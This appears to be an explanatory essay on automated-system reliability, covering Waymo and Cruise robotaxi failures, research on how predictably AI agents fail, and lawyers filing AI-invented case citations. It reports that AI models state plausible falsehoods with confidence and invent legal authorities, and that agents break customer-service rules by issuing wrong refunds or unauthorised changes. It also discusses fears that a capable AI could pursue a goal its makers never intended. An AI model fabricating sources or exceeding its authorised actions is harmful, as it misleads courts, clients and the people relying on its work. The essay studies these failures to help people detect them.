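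In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to decide whether the correction was adequate. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the regulator found that most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, but it keeps the total confidential. The correction could still have made each car commit violations less often, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the correction was complete, while NHTSA's earlier inquiry stayed open for almost a year afterwards. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times), but schools were closed for part of that time.

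It is also unclear whether the cars were worse than people around school buses. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, claimed in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas* that they were better. Koopman roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse. The Austin district had issued more than 7,000 citations when Waymo had received 24, or about one in 290. Waymo's cars did worse than people if they made up less than one in 290 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and better if they made up more. Neither side has publicly given that share.

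### Cars that stop in the road

Waymo's failure in San Francisco in December 2025 was obvious. Lung and Carlson (2026) reported in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that a power cut put out traffic lights across the city, and robotaxis stopped in the streets and blocked other cars. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises Safety Concerns*, an aggregator's second-hand summary, adds that Waymo had to shut down its service, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes.

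Waymo explained a few days later that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but that a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

Suppose each of 1,000 cars sends a request for help once every five hours, and an assistant needs one minute to answer. Ten assistants can answer 600 requests an hour, easily enough for the fleet's 200. If a power cut causes each car to send three requests an hour, the total rises to 3,000 and the backlog grows by 2,400 every hour. Human drivers often handle dark junctions badly, but each can decide without waiting in a shared queue.

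Power cuts are a known hazard, so the company could have made this calculation beforehand. It planned to fix the problem by giving the cars information about power cuts, so that they would make fewer requests when crossing junctions where the traffic lights were out. This fix will not be properly tested until the next large power cut.

A single stalled car is much easier to deal with. In March 2026, The Texas Tribune (2026) described how a self-driving car blocked an ambulance at the scene of a shooting in Austin. Within a minute and a half of arriving, a police officer got in and drove it into a nearby garage. A local transport campaigner noted that officers could not have done this four years earlier. Moving dozens of stalled cars this way across a city without traffic lights would have taken much longer.

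### The Cruise crash of October 2023

In an earlier case, Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary and Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, obscured an error that outsiders needed to know about. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that Cruise's early driverless service had more crashes per mile than Waymo's, though the data covered only about 750,000 driverless miles for Cruise.

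On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and steered the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Moving out of traffic is usually sensible after a minor collision, but it is dangerous when the car has lost track of a person it has just hit. Engineers could have foreseen that situation and programmed the car to stay still.

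Cruise's first public accounts and its first written report to NHTSA described the initial collision but left out the dragging. Employees tried to show regulators a video of the whole event. Lawyers whom Cruise later hired to investigate found that poor internet connections had interrupted the video in some meetings, and that the employees had not pointed out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers.

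In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to make them stay still after a similar crash. The update removed the known cause but could not undo the woman's injuries or restore the regulators' trust. A year later, Cruise admitted it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### One update for every car

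Pickford argues that Waymo's 24 citations matter more than their small share of the total suggests. He says in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* that about 98% of the people cited in the first semester were not cited again.

This comparison treats Waymo as one driver. Counted car by car, its record might look much like that of the people, since a single car may have got only one or two citations. But it makes sense to treat the fleet as one driver because all its cars run the same software. A fine may teach one person to stop for school buses, but it doesn't teach other drivers. In Austin, violations fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000 after the district installed its cameras, but thousands of other people still had to learn the rule for themselves.

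Waymo's engineers, by contrast, could change the behaviour of 3,067 cars in 12 days. The August release had spread the fault the same way. Unlike human drivers, the cars in a fleet can all become worse at stopping for buses in the same month, and this cannot be predicted from their earlier safe miles. Koopman argues that if the behaviour was new, the miles driven before it appeared were evidence about different software.

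New miles can replace that evidence sooner for some kinds of harm than for others. Waymo says its cars drive over 4 million miles a week. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a new release would need to drive about 14 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than people. The fleet covers that in less than four weeks. The 250 million miles needed for deaths would take more than a year, and the company would probably have replaced the software several times by then. Illegal passes that end without a collision would never appear in the injury rate, however many miles the cars drove.

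An operator can limit the damage from software errors by installing each release on a few cars first and by testing it on rare situations, such as a stopped school bus. It can also turn every failure it finds into a permanent test for later releases. Driving schools have no comparable way to prevent future drivers from repeating a mistake.

### Whether the injury rate should decide

The argument for letting the injury rate decide is that robotaxis spare people whom human drivers would injure. In early 2026, Waymo estimated that its fleet was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. On its current figures, human drivers would have about one more such crash than its cars every 5 million miles. A commenter on Koopman's article accepted that the company must correct the school bus fault, but asked whether cars that are less safe in a few rare situations are worth having if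 far fewer people die overall. He added that human drivers break traffic rules every day.

A crash outside a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 shows both the advantage and its limits. A child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. But the comparison starts when the child appeared, and a cautious person might already have been driving more slowly. NHTSA is also investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time.

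Koopman argues that repeated violations should have consequences even if nobody gets hurt. A person who passed school buses dozens of times would probably lose their licence, but Texas regulators took no visible action against Waymo. Austin is not allowed to regulate self-driving cars, though the district could issue $300 tickets, or $7,200 for 24 violations. Koopman proposes a points system for self-driving fleets that would force a company to stop operating, or to avoid the situations it handles badly, after repeated dangerous violations.

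Such a system would have to allow for the size of the fleet. Waymo says its cars have driven the equivalent of more than 300 human lifetimes, so a limit designed for one person would eventually take even an excellent fleet off the road. Counting points per mile, or per stopped bus encountered, would be fairer. It would also require Waymo to disclose the figures that could show whether its cars pass stopped buses more often than people do.

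People who judge by expected harm can also support limits that prevent more harm than they cause. The harder case is a limit that would lead to a few more injuries overall but protect schoolchildren from a fault they never agreed to risk, or guard against a bad update that affects thousands of cars on the same morning. A low injury rate in past years is poor evidence about the danger of a bad update. It does count against a broad, long ban, because the injuries that human drivers would cause in the meantime are well documented.

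The Austin school district asked Waymo only to stop driving for about eight hours on school days until it had corrected the fault. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused. Koopman lists less drastic options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to route them away from stopped buses. Waymo has accepted similar limits elsewhere. Head Topics reports that after a Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio in April 2026, the company removed flood-prone roads from its service area while its engineers worked on a fix.

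## Measuring whether AI agents fail predictably

A robotaxi does one job, so engineers can list many of the situations it will meet and test the software on them. People give AI agents built on language models a far wider range of work, and nobody can list all of it beforehand. An office that wants people to handle the cases an agent is likely to get wrong needs to know whether the agent's mistakes follow a pattern, or whether its stated confidence is lower when it is wrong.

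In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier on Security, January 2025), the computer security writer Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders doubt that AI errors are easy to predict or detect. They argue that people tend to err at the edge of their knowledge, in clusters, and more often when tired. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and is likely to admit that she doesn't know calculus. A language model might be as likely to make a calculus mistake as to claim that cabbages eat goats, and it will sound just as confident as when it is right.

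The essay argues from examples and reports no measurements. It also grants that people show some of the same strangeness. A small change of wording can alter a model's answer, but pollsters know that it can alter people's answers too. Two experiments from the previous year had tested parts of the essay's claim on the models of the time.

### Mistakes on easy questions

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The models added numbers, unscrambled anagrams, named cities, answered science questions and reformatted information. The researchers also surveyed people about how hard such questions were, and used the answers to rate each question's difficulty as the percentage of people expected to get it wrong.

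The models made more mistakes on questions that people found harder, but they made some at almost every level of difficulty. No model in Meta's LLaMA family got 60% of the easiest questions right. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, although it was nearly perfect on the easier science questions. A user who has watched a model add two 50-digit numbers has no reason to check its answer to "Add 3913 and 92". Yet a model could get that wrong and answer correctly when the user typed "3913 + 92 =" instead.

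The errors also became harder to detect. Older models often gave no usable answer, which warned the user. Newer ones gave plausible wrong answers in many of these cases, and GPT-4 hardly ever declined to answer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers caused this by penalising hedged answers. In a second survey, people judging the models' answers often accepted wrong ones as correct, even when they could see that the question was hard. They did reliably well only on easy additions and many of the anagrams, where answers are easy to check.

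These results are now out of date. Zhou and colleagues left out models that reason at length or use other software, as most agents do, and most of their participants were not experts in the subjects.

More recent evidence from medicine also suggests that errors cluster. The models in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* answered nearly every question correctly, and their errors were concentrated in questions that required probability calculations or concerned science that was still changing. A clinic could send those two kinds of question to a specialist, but it could not rely on a second model to catch the mistakes, because models from different families gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions. The test was multiple choice, so some matching mistakes would arise by chance.

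### What people expect a model to get right

A pattern in the errors helps only if people can guess it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make that guess. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such responses across 79 kinds of task.

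They point out that a more capable model can do worse in practice if its abilities lead people to trust it with problems it can't solve. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who tries each model briefly may trust the limited one only with arithmetic and the stronger one with all mathematics. If she gives the stronger model equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, a third of its answers are wrong, while the limited model makes no mistakes on the arithmetic she gives it.

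To see whether this happens, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict people's revised estimates, then compared the predictions with the actual answers of eight models. Their score rewards confidence in answers that turn out right and doubt about answers that turn out wrong, with more weight on doubt when mistakes are more serious. For a user who relies on a model when she thinks it has at least a 50% chance of being right, GPT-4 scored best of the eight, at 0.569. For a user who requires a 99% chance, it scored worst, at 0.379, because people who had seen it answer one question well expected too much of it on other questions.

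The reversal is real but small. At the 99% threshold, the best score was only 0.392, from Alpaca, one of the weakest models. It is safer to conclude that GPT-4's greater ability brought no benefit when the stakes were high. The researchers add that expectations may change as people get used to these systems. They also tested what people infer from a single answer, whereas a regular user sees hundreds.

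### Four dimensions of reliability

Agents also act on the world, by issuing refunds or editing files, for example. The fullest attempt to measure how predictably they fail comes from a Princeton University team. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, reviewed how engineers judge aircraft, nuclear plants and other hazardous systems, and drew from this four dimensions of reliability:

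- *Consistency* is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, by similar steps and at a similar cost.
- *Robustness* is how well its success rate holds up when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user words the request differently.
- *Predictability* is how well its stated confidence indicates whether it has succeeded.
- *Safety* is how rarely it breaks the rules it works under, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

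Consistency and predictability are relevant to whether errors can be anticipated and detected. None of the team's twelve metrics directly measures whether errors can be corrected, though destroying data counts as a severe violation.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers and can change their bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solved the task and said so looks overconfident.

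Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's output, so any variation came from less visible sources, such as rounding in the hardware. In further runs, they reworded the instructions, renamed data fields, or gave tool calls a 20% chance of failing. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. Any customer who rents a model can ask for such a rating, though there are more elaborate ways to measure confidence.

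### Two agents that succeed 80% of the time

To score consistency of outcome, the researchers compute

(2*p* − 1)²

for each task, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded, and average the result over all tasks. A task that the agent always completes gets 1, and so does a task that it always fails. A task on which it succeeds half the time gets 0.

Two agents can both succeed in 80% of attempts at 100 tasks but differ in consistency. A steady agent always completes the same 80 tasks and fails the other 20, so every task scores 1 and the agent's consistency is 1. An erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on every attempt at every task, so its consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

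That figure assumes many runs. With only five, the erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average and look somewhat steadier than it is, because luck makes its results on some tasks look more consistent.

An accuracy test cannot tell the two agents apart, but an office would have to manage them very differently.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
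| Tasks with one success and one failure in two runs | 0 | 32 |
| Tasks failed in both of two runs | 20 | 4 |
| Tasks on which most of five runs succeed | 80 | about 94 |

The steady agent's errors are easy to anticipate. Once staff have identified the 20 tasks, they can do those themselves, and an engineer can look for what the tasks have in common. Repeating a task won't reveal these errors to someone who doesn't already know about them, because the agent gives the same wrong answer every time.

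Nobody can predict which task the erratic agent will fail next, but its errors are easier to detect. If staff run it twice and check every task on which the answers differ, they will miss at most 4 errors per 100 tasks. Taking the majority answer from five runs would leave about 6 errors per 100 tasks, with no staff checks. Both figures assume that runs fail independently, which is optimistic. The office must also be able to compare the answers before the agent acts on them, because it may be too late once the agent has sent a refund or deleted a database.

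Real systems can be so erratic that a single test is misleading. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of twelve language models used to automate medical assessment, ran each model three times. Several did excellently on one run and failed outright on another. Some made no mistakes whenever they completed the task, so a buyer who tested them only once might have ranked them among the best.

Consistency isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues note that someone who uses an agent to brainstorm wants different ideas each time. The formula also gives a perfect score to an agent that fails every task, so a high score means little without the success rate.

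### Three measures of confidence

An agent's confidence could reveal its errors without repeated runs. Rabanser and colleagues score confidence in three ways, each on a scale where 1 is best.

1. For calibration, they group the tasks by stated confidence and find the gap in each group between average confidence and the actual success rate. The score is 1 minus the average gap, with larger groups counting for more.
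2. For confidence ranking, they pair every success with every failure. The score is the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence.
3. For the Brier score, they take the difference between confidence and outcome on each task, where success is 1 and failure is 0, and square it. The score is 1 minus the average of these squares.

Suppose an agent states 80% confidence on each of 100 tasks and succeeds on 80. Like the machine that reported 98% in every case, it is perfectly calibrated but gives no sign of which answers are wrong. Another agent also succeeds on 80 tasks, but states 95% confidence on those and 30% on the 20 it fails.

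| | Calibration | Confidence ranking | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always states 80% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| States 95% on successes, 30% on failures | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The second agent is far more useful despite being less well calibrated, because a reviewer who checks everything below 50% will find every error. The first agent's score of 0.50 uses the usual convention of counting a tie as half a point, so it means no better than a coin toss. The formula printed by Rabanser and colleagues gives no points for ties, so the first agent would score 0.

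The Brier score ranks the two agents correctly, and the team uses it alone as the overall score for predictability. However, an agent's score can rise simply because it makes fewer mistakes. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence gets a Brier score of about 0.95, although its confidence is as useless for finding errors as that of the agent that always states 80%.

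### What 24 months of progress changed

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Over 24 months of model releases, it rose only a little, while accuracy rose steadily. The small gain is more striking because the Brier score tends to rise with accuracy anyway. Results differed between the two sets of tasks.

| | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | Barely rose | Rose moderately |
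| Calibration | Improved, and better than on τ-bench | Improved in newer Claude models, but agents remained badly overconfident |
| Confidence ranking | No noticeable improvement, and worse in some of the newest models | Generally improved, but still close to useless for most models |

Schneier and Sanders were therefore roughly right about confidence on the airline tasks, where discarding the answers with the lowest confidence noticeably improved accuracy only for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. They were too pessimistic about GAIA, where most models' confidence modestly separated good answers from bad ones. But some older models could already do this, and newer ones were no better at it. Developers appear to have taught models how often they are right overall, but not which answers are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues can't confirm that anyone aimed for this, because the companies keep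 their training methods private.

Outcome consistency remained low across all the models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task. Small models may also be consistent partly because a model that cannot do a task at all will fail it every time. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes it harder for an auditor to say what an agent normally does.

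Most agents coped well when a tool failed or a data format changed, but several did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the request, especially on GAIA. A slight misreading can send an agent after the wrong information in an open-ended search, but it does little damage on the airline tasks, where the agent has only a few valid actions to choose from.

### How severe the violations were

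For safety, a language model (GPT-4o) read the record of each task, looked for broken rules and rated how serious each violation was. On the airline tasks, the rules required an agent to verify the customer's identity, charge and refund the correct amounts, make no unauthorised changes and resist pressure to bend the airline's policies. A violation counted as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to severity, and the worst violation in a task set the figure for that task. The safety score is

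1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and most of their violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations in every model. As with the parking fines, customers are unlikely to report errors in their favour.

The safety score can hide rare disasters because it averages severity over all tasks. An agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 10% of tasks scores 1 − 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.975. One that commits a grave violation (severity 1) in 2.5% of tasks gets the same score, 1 − 0.025 × 1 = 0.975. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall reliability score to avoid this problem, but the safety score still has it, so a buyer should look at the frequency and severity of violations separately.

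The researchers acknowledge that a language model is an imperfect judge. They also used only two sets of tasks and only one *scaffold* (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) for each. Other scaffolds could produce different results. Agents often run with randomness switched on, which may make them less reliable than the tests suggest. The choice of metrics and the equal weights in the overall score are matters of judgement.

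The airline results also come from only 26 tasks. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time fails about five of them, too few to judge reliably whether it is less confident on the tasks it fails. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all released in April or May 2026, and their successors may behave differently.

### Systematic and erratic failure

The contrast between the steady and the erratic agent also matters for predictions about more powerful AI. Some researchers fear that a very capable system might consistently pursue a goal its makers never intended. Others expect such systems to fail in muddled ways that serve no goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common, using a standard result from statistics:

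error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the researchers' term for the share of the error that comes from variance. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the steady agent scores 0 every time on each of the 20 tasks it fails, so all of its error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0. The erratic agent averages 0.8 on every task. Its squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which add up to a total error of 0.20. Its error-incoherence is therefore 0.16 ÷ 0.20, or 80%.

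Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually repeating each one at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the erratic share of its error. This is partly because harder questions take longer. But the pattern also held between long and short attempts at the same question, which were right about equally often.

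The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models were less erratic than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they were at least as erratic, although that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards a target. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they improved faster at identifying the target than at moving towards it consistently.

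Hägele and colleagues predict from this that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In office work, such errors would be hard to anticipate, but repeating the task could reveal them. Combining answers from o4-mini reduced the variance as expected from theory, to half with two answers and a tenth with ten, but did not change the bias. The researchers caution that combining answers is impractical for agents that act in the world, where nobody can reset the situation and try again.

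Two features of the study limit the prediction. First, the share of error that is erratic can rise even as erratic errors become rarer. If the erratic agent's success rate rose from 80% to 95% on every task, its error-incoherence would rise to 95%, although it made only a quarter as many mistakes. Second, the tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models had been trained towards the right goal. They worry that bias would dominate where people specify the wrong goal. For example, the hospital algorithm predicted cost when doctors cared about illness, and repeated runs would not have removed that bias.

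### Whether greater capability makes the measures redundant

A sceptic could argue that these measurements will soon be unnecessary. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can correctly state 100% confidence every time. If models keep improving, developers might do better to work on accuracy and expect reliability to follow.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep devising harder tasks. Until agents are perfect, two with the same accuracy can differ in whether anyone can tell where they will fail. How much this matters depends on whether someone checks the output before it takes effect. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who does, but unacceptable where no one does.

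Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reach a similar view from the tradition that produced FMEA. They argue that average benchmark accuracy measures what a system can do, while a claim about reliability has to define failure, specify the conditions under which the system will work, and give evidence. That evidence no longer applies once someone changes the model, its instructions or its tools, so even a system with a very good record then needs new evidence.

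Pan and colleagues also report experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Such agents are little use as a check on each other, and an accuracy score for a single agent cannot show whether agents fail together.

The sceptic's point is strongest when accuracy is very high, and an example with invented numbers shows roughly how high. Suppose an office has 1,000 tasks, and its staff can check 100 of them and correct every error they see. One agent succeeds on 95% of tasks, but its confidence doesn't help predict its errors. If staff check 100 tasks at random, they find about 5 of its 50 errors, and about 45 remain. Another agent succeeds on only 90% of tasks, but 80 of its 100 errors are among the 100 tasks on which it is least confident. If staff check those 100, 20 errors remain. The more accurate agent would have to cut its error rate from 5% to about 2.2%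 to leave only 20 errors.

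## Invented legal citations: easy to detect, often missed

Staff who check an AI agent's doubtful answers need a way to tell whether an answer is right. A short search is enough to catch one well-known mistake, the invented legal citation. Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments, and a language model asked for such decisions sometimes invents one, complete with the names of the parties and a page reference. Even so, invented cases keep reaching judges because the people who could look them up often don't check.

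### From New York to the English High Court

The first widely known case was in New York in 2023. Lawyers suing the airline Avianca over a personal injury used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers who had cited them submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023), in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, imposed a $5,000 penalty and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Ambrogi (2023) reports in *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* that Castel might not have punished them if they had promptly admitted the mistake.

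Castel attached one of the fake opinions to his ruling as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the main American legal databases, at first published the opinion's full text and added links from it to other fake cases. They removed the text within a few days.

Two years later, the English High Court dealt with a similar failure. *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (Dame Victoria Sharp, 2025) describes a man's claim that a London council should house him while it reviewed a decision about his housing. His barrister cited five cases that did not exist. One of them, *El Gendi*, carried the reference number of a real decision about a charity's business rates.

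The council's solicitor wrote on 4 February 2025 that he could not find the five cases. The law centre acting for the claimant asked the barrister for copies that day and several times afterwards, but apparently never searched for the cases itself. In March, it sent the council a reply, drafted by the barrister, that dismissed the mistakes as "cosmetic errors". A judge later ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

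The barrister denied using AI for legal research, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising it. The High Court thought she had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it. Either would be contempt of court, but the judges decided not to start proceedings. Sharp noted that the barrister could have checked the cases on the National Archives website or in her professional body's library. Regulators and professional bodies had been warning lawyers about invented citations since 2023.

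### What the database can show

Damien Charlotin's database lists decisions from many countries in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database had 212 entries on 16 July 2025, according to a mailing-list message (Jones, 2025). By 10 October 2026, it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026).

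Of the American entries, 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. Vaquill counts 4 of the lawyers' entries for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to October. In 466 of the 587, the AI tool is listed only as implied or unidentified. ChatGPT and other GPT models are named most often, but roughly 30 to 40 entries name products sold specifically to lawyers.

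The database shows that courts are dealing with many more of these filings, but not how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are. The 361 entries for 2026 would be 1% of 36,100 filings but only 0.01% of 3.61 million. The rise could also reflect wider use of AI, more suspicious opponents or more thorough collecting by Charlotin.

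Even known cases are hard to count. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put a warning on 889 and Westlaw on 797. All three counts leave out filings in which nobody noticed the error or the court never mentioned it in writing. A fall in the counts could therefore mean either that lawyers had started checking their citations or that opposing lawyers were no longer looking for errors.

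### One brief, from drafting to default judgment

Judge Katherine Polk Failla's account of the trademark case *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* shows who could have caught the invented citations. On 20 June 2025, Steven Feldman, the lawyer for the defendant Affable, asked a New York federal court to dismiss the claim. Of the 60 cases cited in his brief, 14 did not exist. Failla could not get a clear explanation of how he had used AI, but concluded that it had generated the false citations.

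Feldman had the first chance to check. He had no subscription to Westlaw or Lexis but knew he could use them at a bar association library. He told the court that he hadn't had time to go and had instead had AI programs review the brief three times. He suggested that these programs had introduced the errors, but Failla did not believe this. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself.

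Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, found the errors within two days. He sent Feldman a list of at least 13 cases that did not exist and 8 real ones that did not contain the words quoted from them. Feldman asked MacMull to check a new draft, and then falsely claimed to have told the court about the problem. MacMull refused to check the draft and wrote to the judge himself on 26 June.

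Feldman's written explanation to the court contained another error. It attributed to *Mata* a quotation that came from an article about the case. In August, he filed another brief that cited an invented case in place of a real one he had previously cited correctly. MacMull caught that error too.

Failla refused to let Feldman replace the brief with a corrected one, struck it from the record and, in February 2026, entered default judgment against Affable. The company lost without a ruling on its arguments because American law holds clients to what their lawyers do. In October, Failla ordered Feldman to pay MacMull $38,877.59 for his work on the matter, as National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports.

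Checking the citations would have been far cheaper. If looking up a citation takes two minutes, checking 60 would take two hours and cost $1,150 at the $575 hourly rate that Failla accepted as reasonable for MacMull.

### Errors that are harder to expose

A search for a case by name will reveal that it does not exist, but other false citations take more work to expose.

| Error | Example | What exposes it |
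|---|---|---|
| Invented case | *El Gendi*, with a real case's reference number | Comparing the name with the case at that reference |
| Invented quotation from a real case | Feldman's quotation from *Mata* | Searching the text of the decision |
| Real source that does not support the claim | The Housing Act in *Ayinde* | Reading and understanding the source |

The barrister in *Ayinde* wrote that the Housing Act requires a council to provide accommodation during a review, but the Act says that the council "may" do so. The council's solicitor pointed this out in his second letter, two weeks after he had first questioned the five cases. The law centre's reply conceded errors in the citations but defended its reading of the Act. A misreading can pass for a legal argument, so it is easier to keep defending than an invented case that an opponent has looked for and not found.

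Software made for lawyers reduces the risk of invention by searching a collection of real documents before a language model writes the answer. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found such tools still *hallucinated* (produced plausible falsehoods) at rates of 17% to 33%. At the lower rate, if errors were unrelated, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have an 84% chance of getting at least one hallucinated answer.

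Those rates are for products now at least a year old, and lawyers still get into trouble with newer ones. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's AI tool, CoCounsel. According to Vaquill, the appeals court warned that the risk remains even when a trusted legal company provides the software.

### Why lawyers do not look

A person who forgets a case's name will usually leave a gap or look it up. A language model can fill the gap with an invented reference that is complete and correctly formatted, so nothing on the page prompts a reader to check it. Asking the model how sure it is may not help either, because many AI agents' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right.

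Most citations are also real. In Feldman's brief, 46 of the 60 cases existed. Checking ten at random would still have had about a 95% chance of turning up a fake, so a spot check would probably have stopped him. But if a better tool invented only one citation in 500, about one 60-case brief in nine would contain a fake. A careful lawyer could check every citation in ten briefs, spending about twenty hours at two minutes each, and still have a 30% chance of finding nothing wrong. She might reasonably decide that checking was a waste of time and stop before she reached a brief with a fake in it.

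Checking citations also takes some of the time that AI saved. A lawyer who skips the check keeps all of that time, while much of the harm from a mistake falls on the client, the opponent and the court.

When several people work on a document, each may also assume that someone else has checked it. The law centre in *Ayinde* did not normally verify citations from the specialist barristers it relied on. It had not occurred to its staff that a barrister would cite cases that did not exist. That trust made sense when an invented case usually meant deliberate fraud, for which an English barrister had once gone to prison. AI has made it possible to cite invented cases by accident, but the law centre had not changed its procedures.

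In a Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a local lawyer received a brief from his colleagues at the last minute, and the court discovered that it cited fake authorities. A magistrate judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only his two colleagues.

Opponents have the strongest reason to look for fake cases, because finding one discredits the other side. MacMull's check worked for this reason, but it came after the brief had reached the court.

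### A second model as the checker

An office could have a second language model check the first one's citations, rather than rely on its opponents to catch the invented ones. This works best if the two models make different mistakes, as with two radiologists reading the same mammogram.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much models' mistakes differ. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another, HELM. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

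| | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (71 models) | 60% | 33% |
| Other leaderboard (349 models) | 42% | 13% |

Choosing the second model from another company helps only a little. When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more, with agreement about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. One model from Google and one from Writer, companies with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

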